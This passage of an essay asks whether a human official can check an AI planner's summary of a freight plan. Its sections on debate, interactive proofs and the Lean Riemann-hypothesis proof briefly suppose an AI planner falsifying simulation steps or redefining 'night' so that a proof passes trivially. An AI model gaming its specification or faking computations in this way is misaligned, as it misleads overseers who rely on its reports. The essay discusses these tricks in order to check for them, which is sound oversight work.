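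All of these figures depend on the table. Arda and Yener acknowledge that finding the best measure of similarity between a text and its summary "remains an active research topic". For real texts, they use a language model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, then take the squared distance between the lists. This distance agrees fairly well with people's judgments of similarity, but it would probably be small between "the hospital road will stay open" and "the hospital road will not stay open".

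A measure based on questions looks more suitable for a reviewer. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (Claypoole, Gong and colleagues, 2025) treats a document as a collection of questions and answers. The distance between two documents is one minus the number of questions answerable from both divided by the number answerable from either. But in one of the paper's examples, "the sky is blue" and "the sky is not blue" are only half the maximum distance apart, because both answer the question of whether the sky is blue. By this measure, a summary that was wrong about the hospital road could still get partial credit for mentioning it.

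De Rooij and Vitányi describe a more neutral approach from the theory of single objects. It uses the *minimal sufficient statistic*, which is roughly the shortest description that captures all the structure in an object and leaves out only noise. A longer description would only add noise. Suppose 1,000 southern households lose and 9,000 northern ones gain, except for three that lose for no discernible reason. The minimal sufficient statistic would give the division between north and south but treat the identity of the three as noise, even though they may be the households the official is worried about.

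If the planner knows how the official decides, the definition of a faithful summary gives a distortion measure. The distortion is 0 if the summary leads to the decision the official would make with full knowledge, and 1 otherwise. One bit is then always enough, because it can tell the official whether to approve or reject the plan. The limit on length becomes a problem when the planner doesn't know what the decision depends on.

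Suppose the official would reject the plan if one particular household lost, and the planner has no idea which. The summary must then include all 10,000 entries to be right in every case. If it may be wrong 11% of the time, averaged over the households, it still needs about 5,000 bits. But the official can name the household in 14 bits and the planner can answer in one, so a 15-bit exchange can replace the 10,000-bit summary.

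This works only if the official knows what to ask. Otherwise somebody has to guess what might matter, as the designers of the British table did. A longer summary can cover more guesses, which is one good reason to allow more than two pages. Shared knowledge also helps, because the message can leave out what sender and receiver both know. De Rooij and Vitányi show how to count that knowledge. For example, an official who knows the map doesn't need to be told that the valley road passes the hospital.

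### Counting length and work together

Shannon's theory counts bits but not the work of decoding them. Sunehag's October 2026 paper sets limits on both. A system has a *work budget* and an *input bound*, which limits how much anyone may tell it about a task. Its *least work* is the smallest budget that lets it reach a given standard of performance with the most helpful input the bound allows. *Depth* is the least work when the input may be only slightly longer than the shortest description of an acceptable answer.

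We can also fix the budget and ask how long the input must be. Sunehag calls this *work-bounded complexity*. For the official, it is the length of the shortest summary from which they can reach the right decision in one afternoon. With unlimited time, "run this model" might be enough, but deciding in an afternoon requires a longer summary.

Sunehag illustrates the trade-off with a search for a hidden string. In a version for the freight plan, 20 road works might each take place in summer or winter, with only one of the 1,048,576 possible timetables keeping the hospital road open throughout. An official who checks timetables one at a time may need a million checks. If the summary gives the season for ten of the road works, 1,024 timetables remain, and if it gives all 20, only one remains. Each season given adds one bit to the summary and halves the number of timetables left to check. This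 holds for checking timetables one at a time, and a cleverer official might need fewer checks without any hints.

A system's *grasp* of a task is the performance levels it can reach at each work budget, for a fixed input bound. It depends on what the system has already learned. An official who used to run a haulage firm may need ten minutes for a summary that takes a colleague all afternoon, having done much of the work years ago. So a two-page summary can be long enough for one reviewer and too short for another.

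Because least work assumes the most helpful input, the single word "approve" is again a perfect summary whenever approval is right. Sunehag notes that depth measures little once the input is long enough to contain the answer, and almost any input can contain a yes or no. The framework is more informative when we measure the work the official needs for a family of related tasks, such as judging the next plan or the same plan without the night trains. The word "approve" doesn't help with either task, but an explanation that tolls move containers to rail only while the trains have room helps with both.

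Sunehag judges mathematical proofs in a similar way. In September 2026 about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours, wrote some 130 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), and proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time, even when the force acting on the fluid is smooth. The result fits in one sentence, but we cannot learn from that sentence, or from the amount of computation, whether anybody understands fluids better. Sunehag's test is whether the proof, or an explanation of it, gives people ideas that reduce their work on related problems. There are early signs that it does. A paper posted the next day built a further result on the proof with the help of a language model, and another study explained part of the proof more accessibly.

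The same test could work for consequence summaries. After reading one, an official could answer questions about unannounced variations of the plan, and an examiner could record how many answers were right within an hour. The official wouldn't have to list any criteria beforehand. But someone would still have to write the questions, and a summary that omits the hospital will pass if the examiner doesn't think to ask about it.

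## Whether the limit binds the AI planner as much as the human reviewer

The planner may have a data center and several months to work on the freight plan, while the official has an afternoon. Whether irreducibility limits both of them depends on whether the task is computing an outcome, reporting it, or checking the report.

Finding an answer, reporting it and checking it can differ enormously in difficulty. To find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, a person without a computer might try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until 83 works. Reporting the answer, 83 and 97, takes one line, and checking it takes one multiplication. The color of rule 30's billionth center cell is just as easy to report, but without a proof it is harder to check.

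Irreducibility is a claim only about computation, and it matters more for some effects of the plan than for others. There may be some effects that neither the planner nor the official can compute. The planner may have simulated other effects, or found a shortcut that the official doesn't know. It may also keep some quantities near a target by correcting them as it goes, without predicting them.

### Effects that nobody can compute

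Chaos can make prediction impossible for a forecaster of any intelligence. In the row of billiard balls ten diameters apart, an error in direction grows about tenfold with each collision, so a planner that measures the first ball a million times more precisely than a person can predict only six more collisions. Quantum mechanics also sets a minimum error, because nobody can know a ball's position and speed exactly at the same time. For an ordinary billiard ball, this minimum is roughly 10^-17 meters, and it grows to the size of a ball after about 15 collisions. Beyond that point, a superintelligent planner can predict the balls' positions no better than a beginner can.

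An AI system might have no advantage over people because a task is too easy or because it is too hard. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and nobody can predict the twentieth collision better than chance.

The planner may still be able to predict averages. It might expect ice to close the hospital road for nine days a winter without knowing which days. But it may be unable to predict even averages if a system can settle into more than one long-run state. Suppose the port's largest shipping line might stay or leave, and small events decide which. Lorry traffic then has two possible averages, and the planner can give only a probability for each. It is hard to show that a system as messy as a regional economy is chaotic in the strict sense, so we can't say how much of the freight plan this argument covers.

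We also don't know how close people already are to the limit in predicting world events. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI models and people to estimate the probabilities of future events. It uses a Brier score from 0 (perfect) to 1, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101. "Superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, scored 0.081, and the trend suggested that models would catch up with them around the end of 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since. Even the superforecasters' score is about what someone would get by giving a 72% probability to events that all happen. If models stop improving near that level, it may be roughly the limit for everyone, but if they go far past it, the superforecasters were far from the limit.

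A sensible plan doesn't depend on anything its planner can't predict or control. If the freight plan needs the night trains to carry 1,200 containers, the planner must have a reason to expect this, such as a forecast, a contract with the railway or a way of correcting a shortfall. It can report that reason to the official. If nobody can foresee which hauliers will go bankrupt, a competent planner will propose a plan that works whichever ones do.

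Side effects are different, because a plan can meet its targets even if the planner hasn't foreseen them. Lorries may reach the port on time while rents on the coast road double and container traffic delays ambulances. The planner's skill at meeting its targets is therefore no evidence that it has foreseen these effects. An official who asks about a particular side effect can get the planner to investigate it, but if nobody can compute the effect, the planner is no better placed than the official to predict it. An honest summary would then include one line saying that the planner doesn't know.

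### Steering instead of predicting

A pinball expert can't predict where the ball will be after it hits several bumpers, but can catch it on a flipper, hold it still and aim again, which keeps it out of the parts of the table where prediction fails. Similarly, a planner that can't predict a chaotic system may be able to avoid relying on that system.

The AI planner may even be able to exploit the chaos, since a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. In the early 1980s NASA used small amounts of fuel and several passes by the Moon to redirect an old spacecraft to a comet, which it reached in 1985. But the flight controllers had to know what each push would do, so they could not steer further ahead than they could predict. They also had to keep measuring the craft's path and correcting it, because any remaining errors would otherwise have grown.

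People can also push back against a plan, even in a chaotic system. A spacecraft has no plans of its own, but hauliers who dislike a toll can change their routes, share loads or lobby the regional council. They know less about the whole network than the planner does, but they may react faster than it and can undo much of what it is trying to achieve.

Ordinary feedback doesn't depend on chaos or require much knowledge. One example is the rule that raises a toll by 5% after each month with long queues. Suppose the coast road carries 2,300 lorries a day, queues disappear at 2,000, and the toll starts at €10. If each rise cuts traffic by 2%, the queues are gone after seven months, with the toll at about €14. If each rise cuts traffic by only 1%, it takes 14 months and the toll reaches €19.80. The rule would therefore still work if hauliers cared half as much about price as the planner expected.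 But if each rise cuts traffic by only 0.5%, the toll reaches its €20 maximum with more than 2,100 lorries a day still on the road.

For the queues, then, the official can do without a ten-year forecast if they know what the system measures, how often it makes corrections, and what happens when it reaches the maximum. These facts can be stated briefly, and the official can check most of them by reading the rule.

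Feedback can correct only the effects that somebody measures. The lorries that leave the coast road might go through a village with no traffic counter, and that would count as a success under the rule. Feedback also works only if the effects can be undone. The planner can lower a toll next month, but it can't bring back a haulage firm that closed or a patient who died in a delayed ambulance. For irreversible effects, the official still needs either a prediction or a hard limit, such as the barrier on the hospital road.

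### Shortcuts that only the planner has

An effect may look irreducible to the official only because the official doesn't know the shortcut. For example, Hashlife, a method that the programmer Bill Gosper published in 1984, speeds up the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that runs on a square grid and is a universal computer.

The contents of an 8×8 square of cells determine its central 4×4 square two steps later, because influence travels only one cell per step. Hashlife computes and stores this result once for each different 8×8 pattern that occurs. It uses the stored results to compute the center of each 16×16 square four steps later, then the center of each 32×32 square eight steps later, and so on. Doubling the square's width doubles the number of steps, so about 30 doublings cover a billion steps.

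Hashlife works very well when the same squares keep recurring. One pattern, the glider gun, sends out a small moving shape every 30 steps forever, and Hashlife can quickly find the roughly 33 million shapes that exist after a billion steps. If the starting grid is random, few squares recur at first, and Hashlife can be slower than running the rule step by step. A planner could do the same for traffic by storing how each junction responds to each common pattern of arrivals. The official would need to see only the result, not the stored table, but would have to find some other reason to trust it.

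Protein structure prediction is a more impressive case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Simulating this atom by atom requires time steps of about 10^-15 seconds, so a protein that takes a thousandth of a second to fold needs about a trillion steps. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the final shapes without simulating the folding. The organizers compared predictions with measured structures that nobody had published yet. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

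AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured structures. It also compared related proteins from different species, since two parts of a chain that change together during evolution are often in contact. Neither source would help much with random chains of amino acids, most of which have no stable shape to predict. Evolution favored proteins that fold reliably, and this reliability makes the shortcut possible. AI weather models also make forecasts without solving the full physical equations.

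Nobody can follow AlphaFold's reasoning through its millions of parameters, but users can judge a prediction by AlphaFold's record on structures it had not seen and by the confidence score it gives each part. The planner could offer the official the same kind of evidence, but it would need many examples. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 known protein structures, and no region has tried that many freight plans.

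Neural networks don't find shortcuts everywhere. For *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide. The network was given the first part of each pattern and had to predict the rest. It was usually right where the pattern was simple and only vaguely right where it was complicated, and small errors grew as the prediction continued. More training helped, but by the end Wolfram expected little further improvement.

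This is only weak evidence about a modern planner, because the network was small and had seen about one in 600 billion of the possible starting rows. An AI agent today would write a program to run the rule, and Wolfram agrees that an AI system that can do this will get everything right, given a lot of computing. But by his 1985 argument, even such a system can't, in general, get the result without running the steps. If that is right, neither the planner nor the official can find a shortcut where none exists, though the planner is far better at finding the shortcuts that do exist and at running the steps when there is none.

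### Checking a long computation

Suppose the planner has simulated ten years of traffic and reports that the hospital road will close in year three. The simplest check is for the official's own staff to rerun the simulation. This is practical if the simulation takes a few minutes, as one of 183 million lorry-days might, but not if it took the planner three months in a data center.

Cryptographers have found computations that take a long time to do but very little time to check. *How hard are verifiable delay functions?* (Sur, 2022) defines a *verifiable delay function* as one that takes a chosen number of steps *T* to compute, even with many processors, while checking the result takes time that grows only with the logarithm of *T*. The usual method is repeated squaring. For example, starting with 2, squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 55 each time gives 4,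 16, 36, 31 and 26. In practice, the number in place of 55 is the product of two secret primes and has hundreds of digits, and *T* can be a billion.

As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to do all *T* squarings in order, but someone who knows them can jump ahead. For 55 = 5 × 11, that person can use the number 4 × 10 = 40 to work out that 1,000 squarings give the same result as four, which is 31. So a process can be irreducible in practice for one party and easy for another because only one of them knows a particular fact.

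A checker without the primes can still check the result, using a proof devised by Benjamin Wesolowski. Five squarings of 2 amount to raising it to the power 2^5 = 32, and the prover claims that the remainder is 26. The checker gets a prime number, say 3. Since 32 = 3 × 10 + 2, the prover also supplies the remainder of 2^10, which is 34. The checker then computes 34^3 × 2^2 and finds that its remainder is indeed 26. In general, for a starting number *g*, a claimed result *y*, a prime *ℓ* and the prover's extra number *π*, the test is

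*y = π^ℓ · g^(2^T mod ℓ),*

where both sides are remainders. The prime depends on the claimed result, so the prover can't choose a convenient one. At a typical level of security, the test takes about 500 squarings even if the prover did a billion.

In Krzysztof Pietrzak's version, the prover supplies the value *z* halfway through the computation, which splits the claim about *T* squarings into two claims about *T*/2 squarings each. The checker picks a random number *r* and uses it to merge them into one claim about *T*/2 squarings, which will almost certainly be false if either half was false. For a billion squarings, 30 rounds leave a single squaring to check.

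Repeated squaring has a convenient algebraic structure that rule 30 and a freight simulation lack. For computations in general there are *interactive proofs*, in which a checker with little computing power asks a powerful prover unpredictable questions. *VDF ⊆ PSPACE* (Sur, 2022) treats verifiable delay functions as a special case of interactive proofs.

Unpredictable questions alone are not enough. If the planner falsified one of the 183 million steps and the official checked 500 at random, the chance of catching it would be one in 366,000. Interactive proofs avoid this problem by turning the record of a computation into a *polynomial*, an expression built from powers of a variable, such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 1,000 can agree for at most 1,000 values of *x*, so if a single false step changes the polynomial, it changes the answer for nearly every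 *x*. A checker who picks *x* at random from a billion values then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing the difference.

Adi Shamir proved that every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, however long the solution takes. For example, running rule 30 on a ring of 300 cells needs very little memory, but judging by smaller rings, the run might last about 10^55 steps before it repeats. An official could in principle use such a proof to check a claim about whether that run ever reaches a certain row, but somebody would first have to know the answer. So irreducibility limits whoever has to compute the outcome, but it doesn't imply that the outcome is equally hard to check.

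The planner has to do extra work to produce a proof. Suppose that proving a ten-year freight simulation takes 100,000 times as much computing as running it. If the run takes three minutes on one computer, a thousand computers could finish the proof in about five hours.

*Debate* needs no algebra, but it requires a second AI system. Suppose one planner claims that the hospital road closes in year three of the simulation, and a rival denies it. The official asks both for the simulated state of the network halfway through. If their answers differ, the error lies in the first half, and if they match, it lies in the second. Each further question halves the stretch in dispute. After 28 questions they disagree about one lorry on one day, and another 14 narrow this to a single operation that the official can check by hand. A false claim loses if either system is honest and can run the simulation.

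Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2023 that debate can work even when some steps need human judgment, such as whether a haulier with a certain contract would accept a night slot. The honest debater does only somewhat more work than the computation itself takes, even against an opponent with far more computing power, and the human judges only a few steps. The proof also covers judgments that involve chance, provided the final answer is not too sensitive to small changes in their probabilities. A forecast that depends on whether one firm moves its warehouse might not meet this condition.

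### A proof that programs checked before people understood it

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Mathematicians could check the proof but not follow it. The hypothesis, which had been the best-known open problem in mathematics, is about where the zeta function equals zero and has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed.

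Alpöge released the proof without a readable paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He wrote that producing a paper containing the details would be routine, but that it would be unreadable. He first put its length at more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000. Reading that many pages at two minutes each would take a full working year.

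The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

1. The formal statement in Mathlib means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had done this and got the same proof file.
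3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Only the first of these needs human judgment, and it concerns a short definition rather than 17 million lines. The third guards against a trick described in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine column, in which someone redefines the symbols in a Lean proof so that the theorem becomes trivially true. A planner could likewise define "night" as the hour between two and three in the morning, then prove that at most 100 lorries a night will pass the hospital. So the official, or someone the official trusts, should write the statement before the planner proves it.

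The first proof was much longer than it needed to be. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checking programs accepted it after a five-hour run. A planner's first explanation may likewise be far longer than necessary, and the official might reasonably ask for a shorter one.

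Understanding came much more slowly. Rubinstein also wrote a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, from 22 November, had 265 pages and still rested on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove. On 4 December, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and its rules require the solution to be broadly accepted as well as correct. Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that the real question in mathematics is "why?", and that the Lean proof doesn't answer it at all.

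Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, describing it as "all human, with no AI". The mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months. Many number theorists withheld judgment because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours. Masullo's proof, though written for people to read, was therefore still only a proposal, while everybody could rely on the proof Alpöge had announced even though nobody understood it.

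The official is in a better position than the mathematicians in one respect, because the official can approve the plan knowing that it won't cut off the town, without knowing why. But an official who doesn't understand the result will have to go back to the planner whenever circumstances change.

### A correct run of a wrong model

A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics, which is enough for a mathematician to know it is true. An equivalent proof for the freight plan would show only that the hospital road stays open in the simulation. How well that predicts what happens to the real road depends on how closely the simulation resembles the region.

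Suppose the planner's model assumes that every haulier will use the night trains when they are cheaper, and so predicts 1,200 containers a night by rail. If a third of those containers belong to hauliers who refuse to use the trains, 400 stay on the roads, some of them on the road past the hospital. A verifiable proof of the run would still pass every test, and two debaters who both accepted the model would agree on the wrong answer. Such errors are familiar from simulations of society, and giving the planner more computing power doesn't remove them.

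The official can look for these errors by comparing the model with events. The planner could run the model on the traffic of the past ten years, or commit to predictions for the first six months of the plan, on condition that the tolls revert if the traffic counts differ too much from them. Rival planners could also debate the assumptions. But no computation can settle whether hauliers will accept the night trains, so the official would have to judge between the planners on evidence such as surveys and earlier schemes.

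A direct test of where the limit lies would use a few hundred real transport schemes about to open. For each, an AI planner would record its forecasts at any length and write a two-page summary. Officials would read only the summary, make their own forecasts and decide whether they would approve the scheme. Some summaries would contain deliberate errors, and the officials could use the planner's proofs and a rival planner to help find them. A few years later, the same officials would learn what had happened and decide again.

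If the planner's full forecasts were wrong about the things that changed the officials' minds, the planner couldn't predict them either, and a longer summary wouldn't have helped. If the forecasts were right but the officials decided wrongly, the summary lost information that the forecasts contained. If the officials decided well from accurate summaries but missed the planted errors, the problem would be in the checking.

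Getting the answer would take years, and the officials would never see what would have happened without each scheme. An experiment on simulated regions could give answers in days and show each region both with and without the scheme, but the planner would then have a perfect model of the region, which no real planner has.

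## Weather and climate forecasts of a range of outcomes

Weather forecasters summarize the future of a chaotic system every day, and within about two weeks they know how good each summary was. Their record is some of the best evidence on how much people can learn from a few numbers about a future that nobody can predict in detail.

### Why detailed forecasts run out

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across the problem by accident in 1961 while trying to repeat part of a run of a simple weather model. He typed in the numbers from a printout, which showed 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first, but the difference between them doubled about every four simulated days, and during the second month the two stopped resembling each other.

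Chaos of this kind sets no final limit on how far ahead we can forecast, because better instruments would keep extending the forecast, though by only four days for each halving of the error. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this. Selz and Craig (2026) explain that motions of many sizes interact in the atmosphere, which limits prediction more than sensitivity to the starting state does by itself.

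Small whirls of air change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster. Suppose errors in weather systems 1,000 kilometers across take five days to spoil the forecast for systems twice that size. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size cuts this time by 37%. Errors in 500-kilometer systems then take 3.2 days to spoil the 1,000-kilometer ones, so a forecast that starts with errors only at 500 kilometers and below lasts 8.2 days. If the errors start at 250 kilometers, it lasts 10.1 days, and if they start at one kilometer, 13.4 days. Measuring everything down to one meter would add only two hours.

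The two-week figure predates this argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Later experiments with more detailed models put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, estimate that forecasts for the middle latitudes could still gain about a week.

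### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that learned from the weather of 1979 to 2015. GraphCast calculates the weather six hours ahead, then uses its own output to calculate the next six hours, and so on. Vonich and Hakim looked for starting states that would have given good long forecasts:

1. Run GraphCast from the usual best estimate of the weather at the start.
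2. Compare the forecast with what happened.
3. Calculate how each number in the starting state would have to change to reduce the error, and change it slightly.
4. Repeat, first for two days of weather and then for longer and longer periods.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of cases that they fitted to 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. The changes to the starting state were no larger than the usual errors in estimating it.

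Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because the method requires data on the weather it is forecasting. Still, Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting state should keep a forecast accurate for a month.

However, a fitted starting state can also make up for faults in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim gave their starting states to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather can't use all of the fitted information. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, and the forecasts improved by about as much. We therefore can't tell from a good fit whether the starting state or the model was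 wrong. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that much of the original gain had come from correcting GraphCast.

There is also reason to doubt that GraphCast provides much evidence about the limit. Selz and Craig, in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that an AI weather model completely failed to reproduce the fast growth of tiny errors. If a model lacks this growth, which is supposed to cause the limit, it can be steered for 30 days whether or not the real atmosphere can.

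Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, suggest that the networks miss the fast growth of errors because they learn from coarse-grained data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a system of equations by Lorenz in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at short intervals reproduced the fast growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. Similarly, Pangu-Weather's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days when it moved in 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days when it moved in one-hour steps.

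This supports Israeli and Goldenfeld's view, since the coarse model predicts the large-scale weather better than the detailed one. But the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often, so its errors accumulate faster, and it produced more small-scale variation than the real data contain. These problems may cause at least some of the drop. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), which tested four recent AI models, concludes that such models need better physical constraints to predict the weather reliably.

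Nobody has a method yet for finding the 30-day starting states in advance, so a detailed forecast for next month is not possible.

### Fifty forecasts instead of one

Forecasters deal with this by running an *ensemble*, which means many simulations from slightly different starting states or models, read together as a range of outcomes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 23 countries founded or later joined as full members, runs one of the best known. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, it has 50 altered runs and one unaltered run, and it starts four times a day. The procedure is roughly as follows:

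1. Combine recent observations with the previous forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere.
2. Make 50 slightly different versions of that estimate. Some differences come from repeating the estimate with small random changes, and others are there because they are the kind that grows fastest.
3. Alter the model as well. Its grid has cells nine kilometers wide, so it needs approximate formulas for clouds and other small things, and each run uses slightly different numbers in them.
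4. Run every version for up to 15 days.
5. Count the outcomes. If the river passes its flood level in 15 of the 50 runs, the forecast chance of a flood is 30%.
6. Check afterwards whether events with a forecast chance of 30% happened about 30% of the time.

If the differences in step 2 are too small, the runs will agree too closely and the forecast will be overconfident. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes how ECMWF tunes these differences until the ensemble's probabilities match the record.

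Each altered run is on average less accurate than the unaltered one, because changing a best estimate usually makes it worse. The runs are useful together because they show a range of possible outcomes. Nine and a half days before Hurricane Sandy hit New Jersey in October 2012, and two days before it formed, the ensemble gave a 25% chance of a severe windstorm in the northeastern United States, according to ECMWF (2013). Someone who saw only the most likely outcome then would have expected nothing unusual.

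### Checking a probability

A forecaster is *reliable* if events with a forecast chance of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* gives an example from three months of rain forecasts made six days ahead. When the ensemble gave a 20% chance, it rained about 20% of the time. When it gave a 90% chance of more than a millimeter, it rained that much only 60% of the time, so a user who knows this can treat such a forecast as a 60% chance.

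Reliability alone is not enough. Suppose a river floods in 20 of 100 weeks. A forecaster who announces a 20% chance every week is perfectly reliable and no use to anyone trying to decide which weeks to prepare for. The Brier score also rewards telling the weeks apart. Its formula is

*BS = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²,*

where *p* is the forecast probability, *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts. This is the version that runs from 0 to 1, and doubling it gives the one that runs to 2.

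Three hypothetical forecasters estimate the chance of a flood for each of the same 100 weeks. Anna always says 20%. Ben says 60% for 20 of the weeks, 12 of which have floods, and 10% for the other 80, eight of which have floods. Carla says 90% for the same 20 weeks and 0% for the rest.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% every week | 0.160 |
| Ben | 60% in 20 weeks, 10% in 80 | 0.120 |
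| Carla | 90% in 20 weeks, 0% in 80 | 0.146 |

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group on checking forecasts, splits the score into three parts:

*BS = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty.*

The uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for everyone, because it depends only on how often floods happen. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate weeks with different chances of a flood. It is 0 for Anna and 0.04 for Ben and Carla. Carla's score is 0.026 worse because her forecasts are unreliable.

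Carla's fault is much easier to fix than Anna's. As Zhu and Ebert note, statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle, but it can't improve resolution. Changing Carla's 90% to 60% and her 0% to 10% produces Ben's forecasts, but working out those corrections requires her record.

### When a 30% chance is enough to act

Suppose protecting a town from a flood costs 20, an unprotected flood costs 100, and protection prevents all of the damage. If 15 of 50 runs pass the flood level, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so paying 20 for protection is better. The two options cost the same when the chance of a flood is 20/100 = 20%, or ten runs out of 50. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* gives the general rule, which is to act whenever the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents. If protection would prevent only 60 of the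 100, the threshold rises to 33%, and 15 runs are no longer enough to justify it.

A summary that gave only the most likely outcome would be "no flood", since 35 of the 50 runs stay below the level, and the mayor would then leave the town unprotected. The 30% figure leads to the better decision and is hardly any longer. It also works for people with different costs, so the forecaster doesn't need to know who is reading. A farmer who must pay 50 to save a crop worth 100 can sensibly do nothing given the same 30%.

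We can also compare the forecasts by how much they save the town. With Anna's forecasts, the town pays 2,000 over the 100 weeks, whether it protects itself every week or never. With Ben's, it pays for protection in 20 weeks and suffers eight floods, which costs 400 + 800 = 1,200. With perfect foresight it would pay 400, so Ben's forecasts save half as much as perfect foresight would. ECMWF made this kind of comparison for real forecasts and found that its ensemble was worth more than its single most detailed forecast to users with any ratio of cost to loss.

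Strictly, "30%" is still not a faithful summary, because a mayor with full knowledge, which nobody has, could avoid the cost of protection in 70% of such cases.

### AI ensembles

Neural networks now produce the best ensemble forecasts. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) describes the first neural ensemble to clearly beat ECMWF's, which it did on 97.4% of 1,320 measures. GenCast moves in steps of 12 hours, so it produces a 15-day forecast in 30 steps and eight minutes, while a physics model needs thousands of steps. This is one of the shortcuts that Wolfram argues are exceptional, although the network had to learn it from decades of weather data.

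ECMWF put its own AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation in July 2025, with a second version in May 2026. Its 50 runs differ because the network adds random noise as it calculates. Training has to teach it how much the runs should differ, which it does with the *continuous ranked probability score*:

*CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.*

Here *F(x)* is the forecast probability that, say, the temperature will be at most *x*, *y* is the temperature that occurs, and 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. For each threshold *x*, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds.

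Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that ECMWF's AI forecasts several days ahead typically had errors 5–15% lower than its physics-based ones. The AI forecasts predicted the paths of tropical storms better but their strength worse. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that, before any statistical correction, the physics ensemble was substantially better at predicting wind speed ten meters above the ground.

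AIFS ENS has also been underconfident. According to Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, its runs differed too much, probably because it used starting differences that ECMWF had tuned for the physics model, whose errors are larger. One remedy is to combine the two kinds of model. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026), steering the physics ensemble with AI forecasts reduced its errors by about as much as switching to AIFS ENS.

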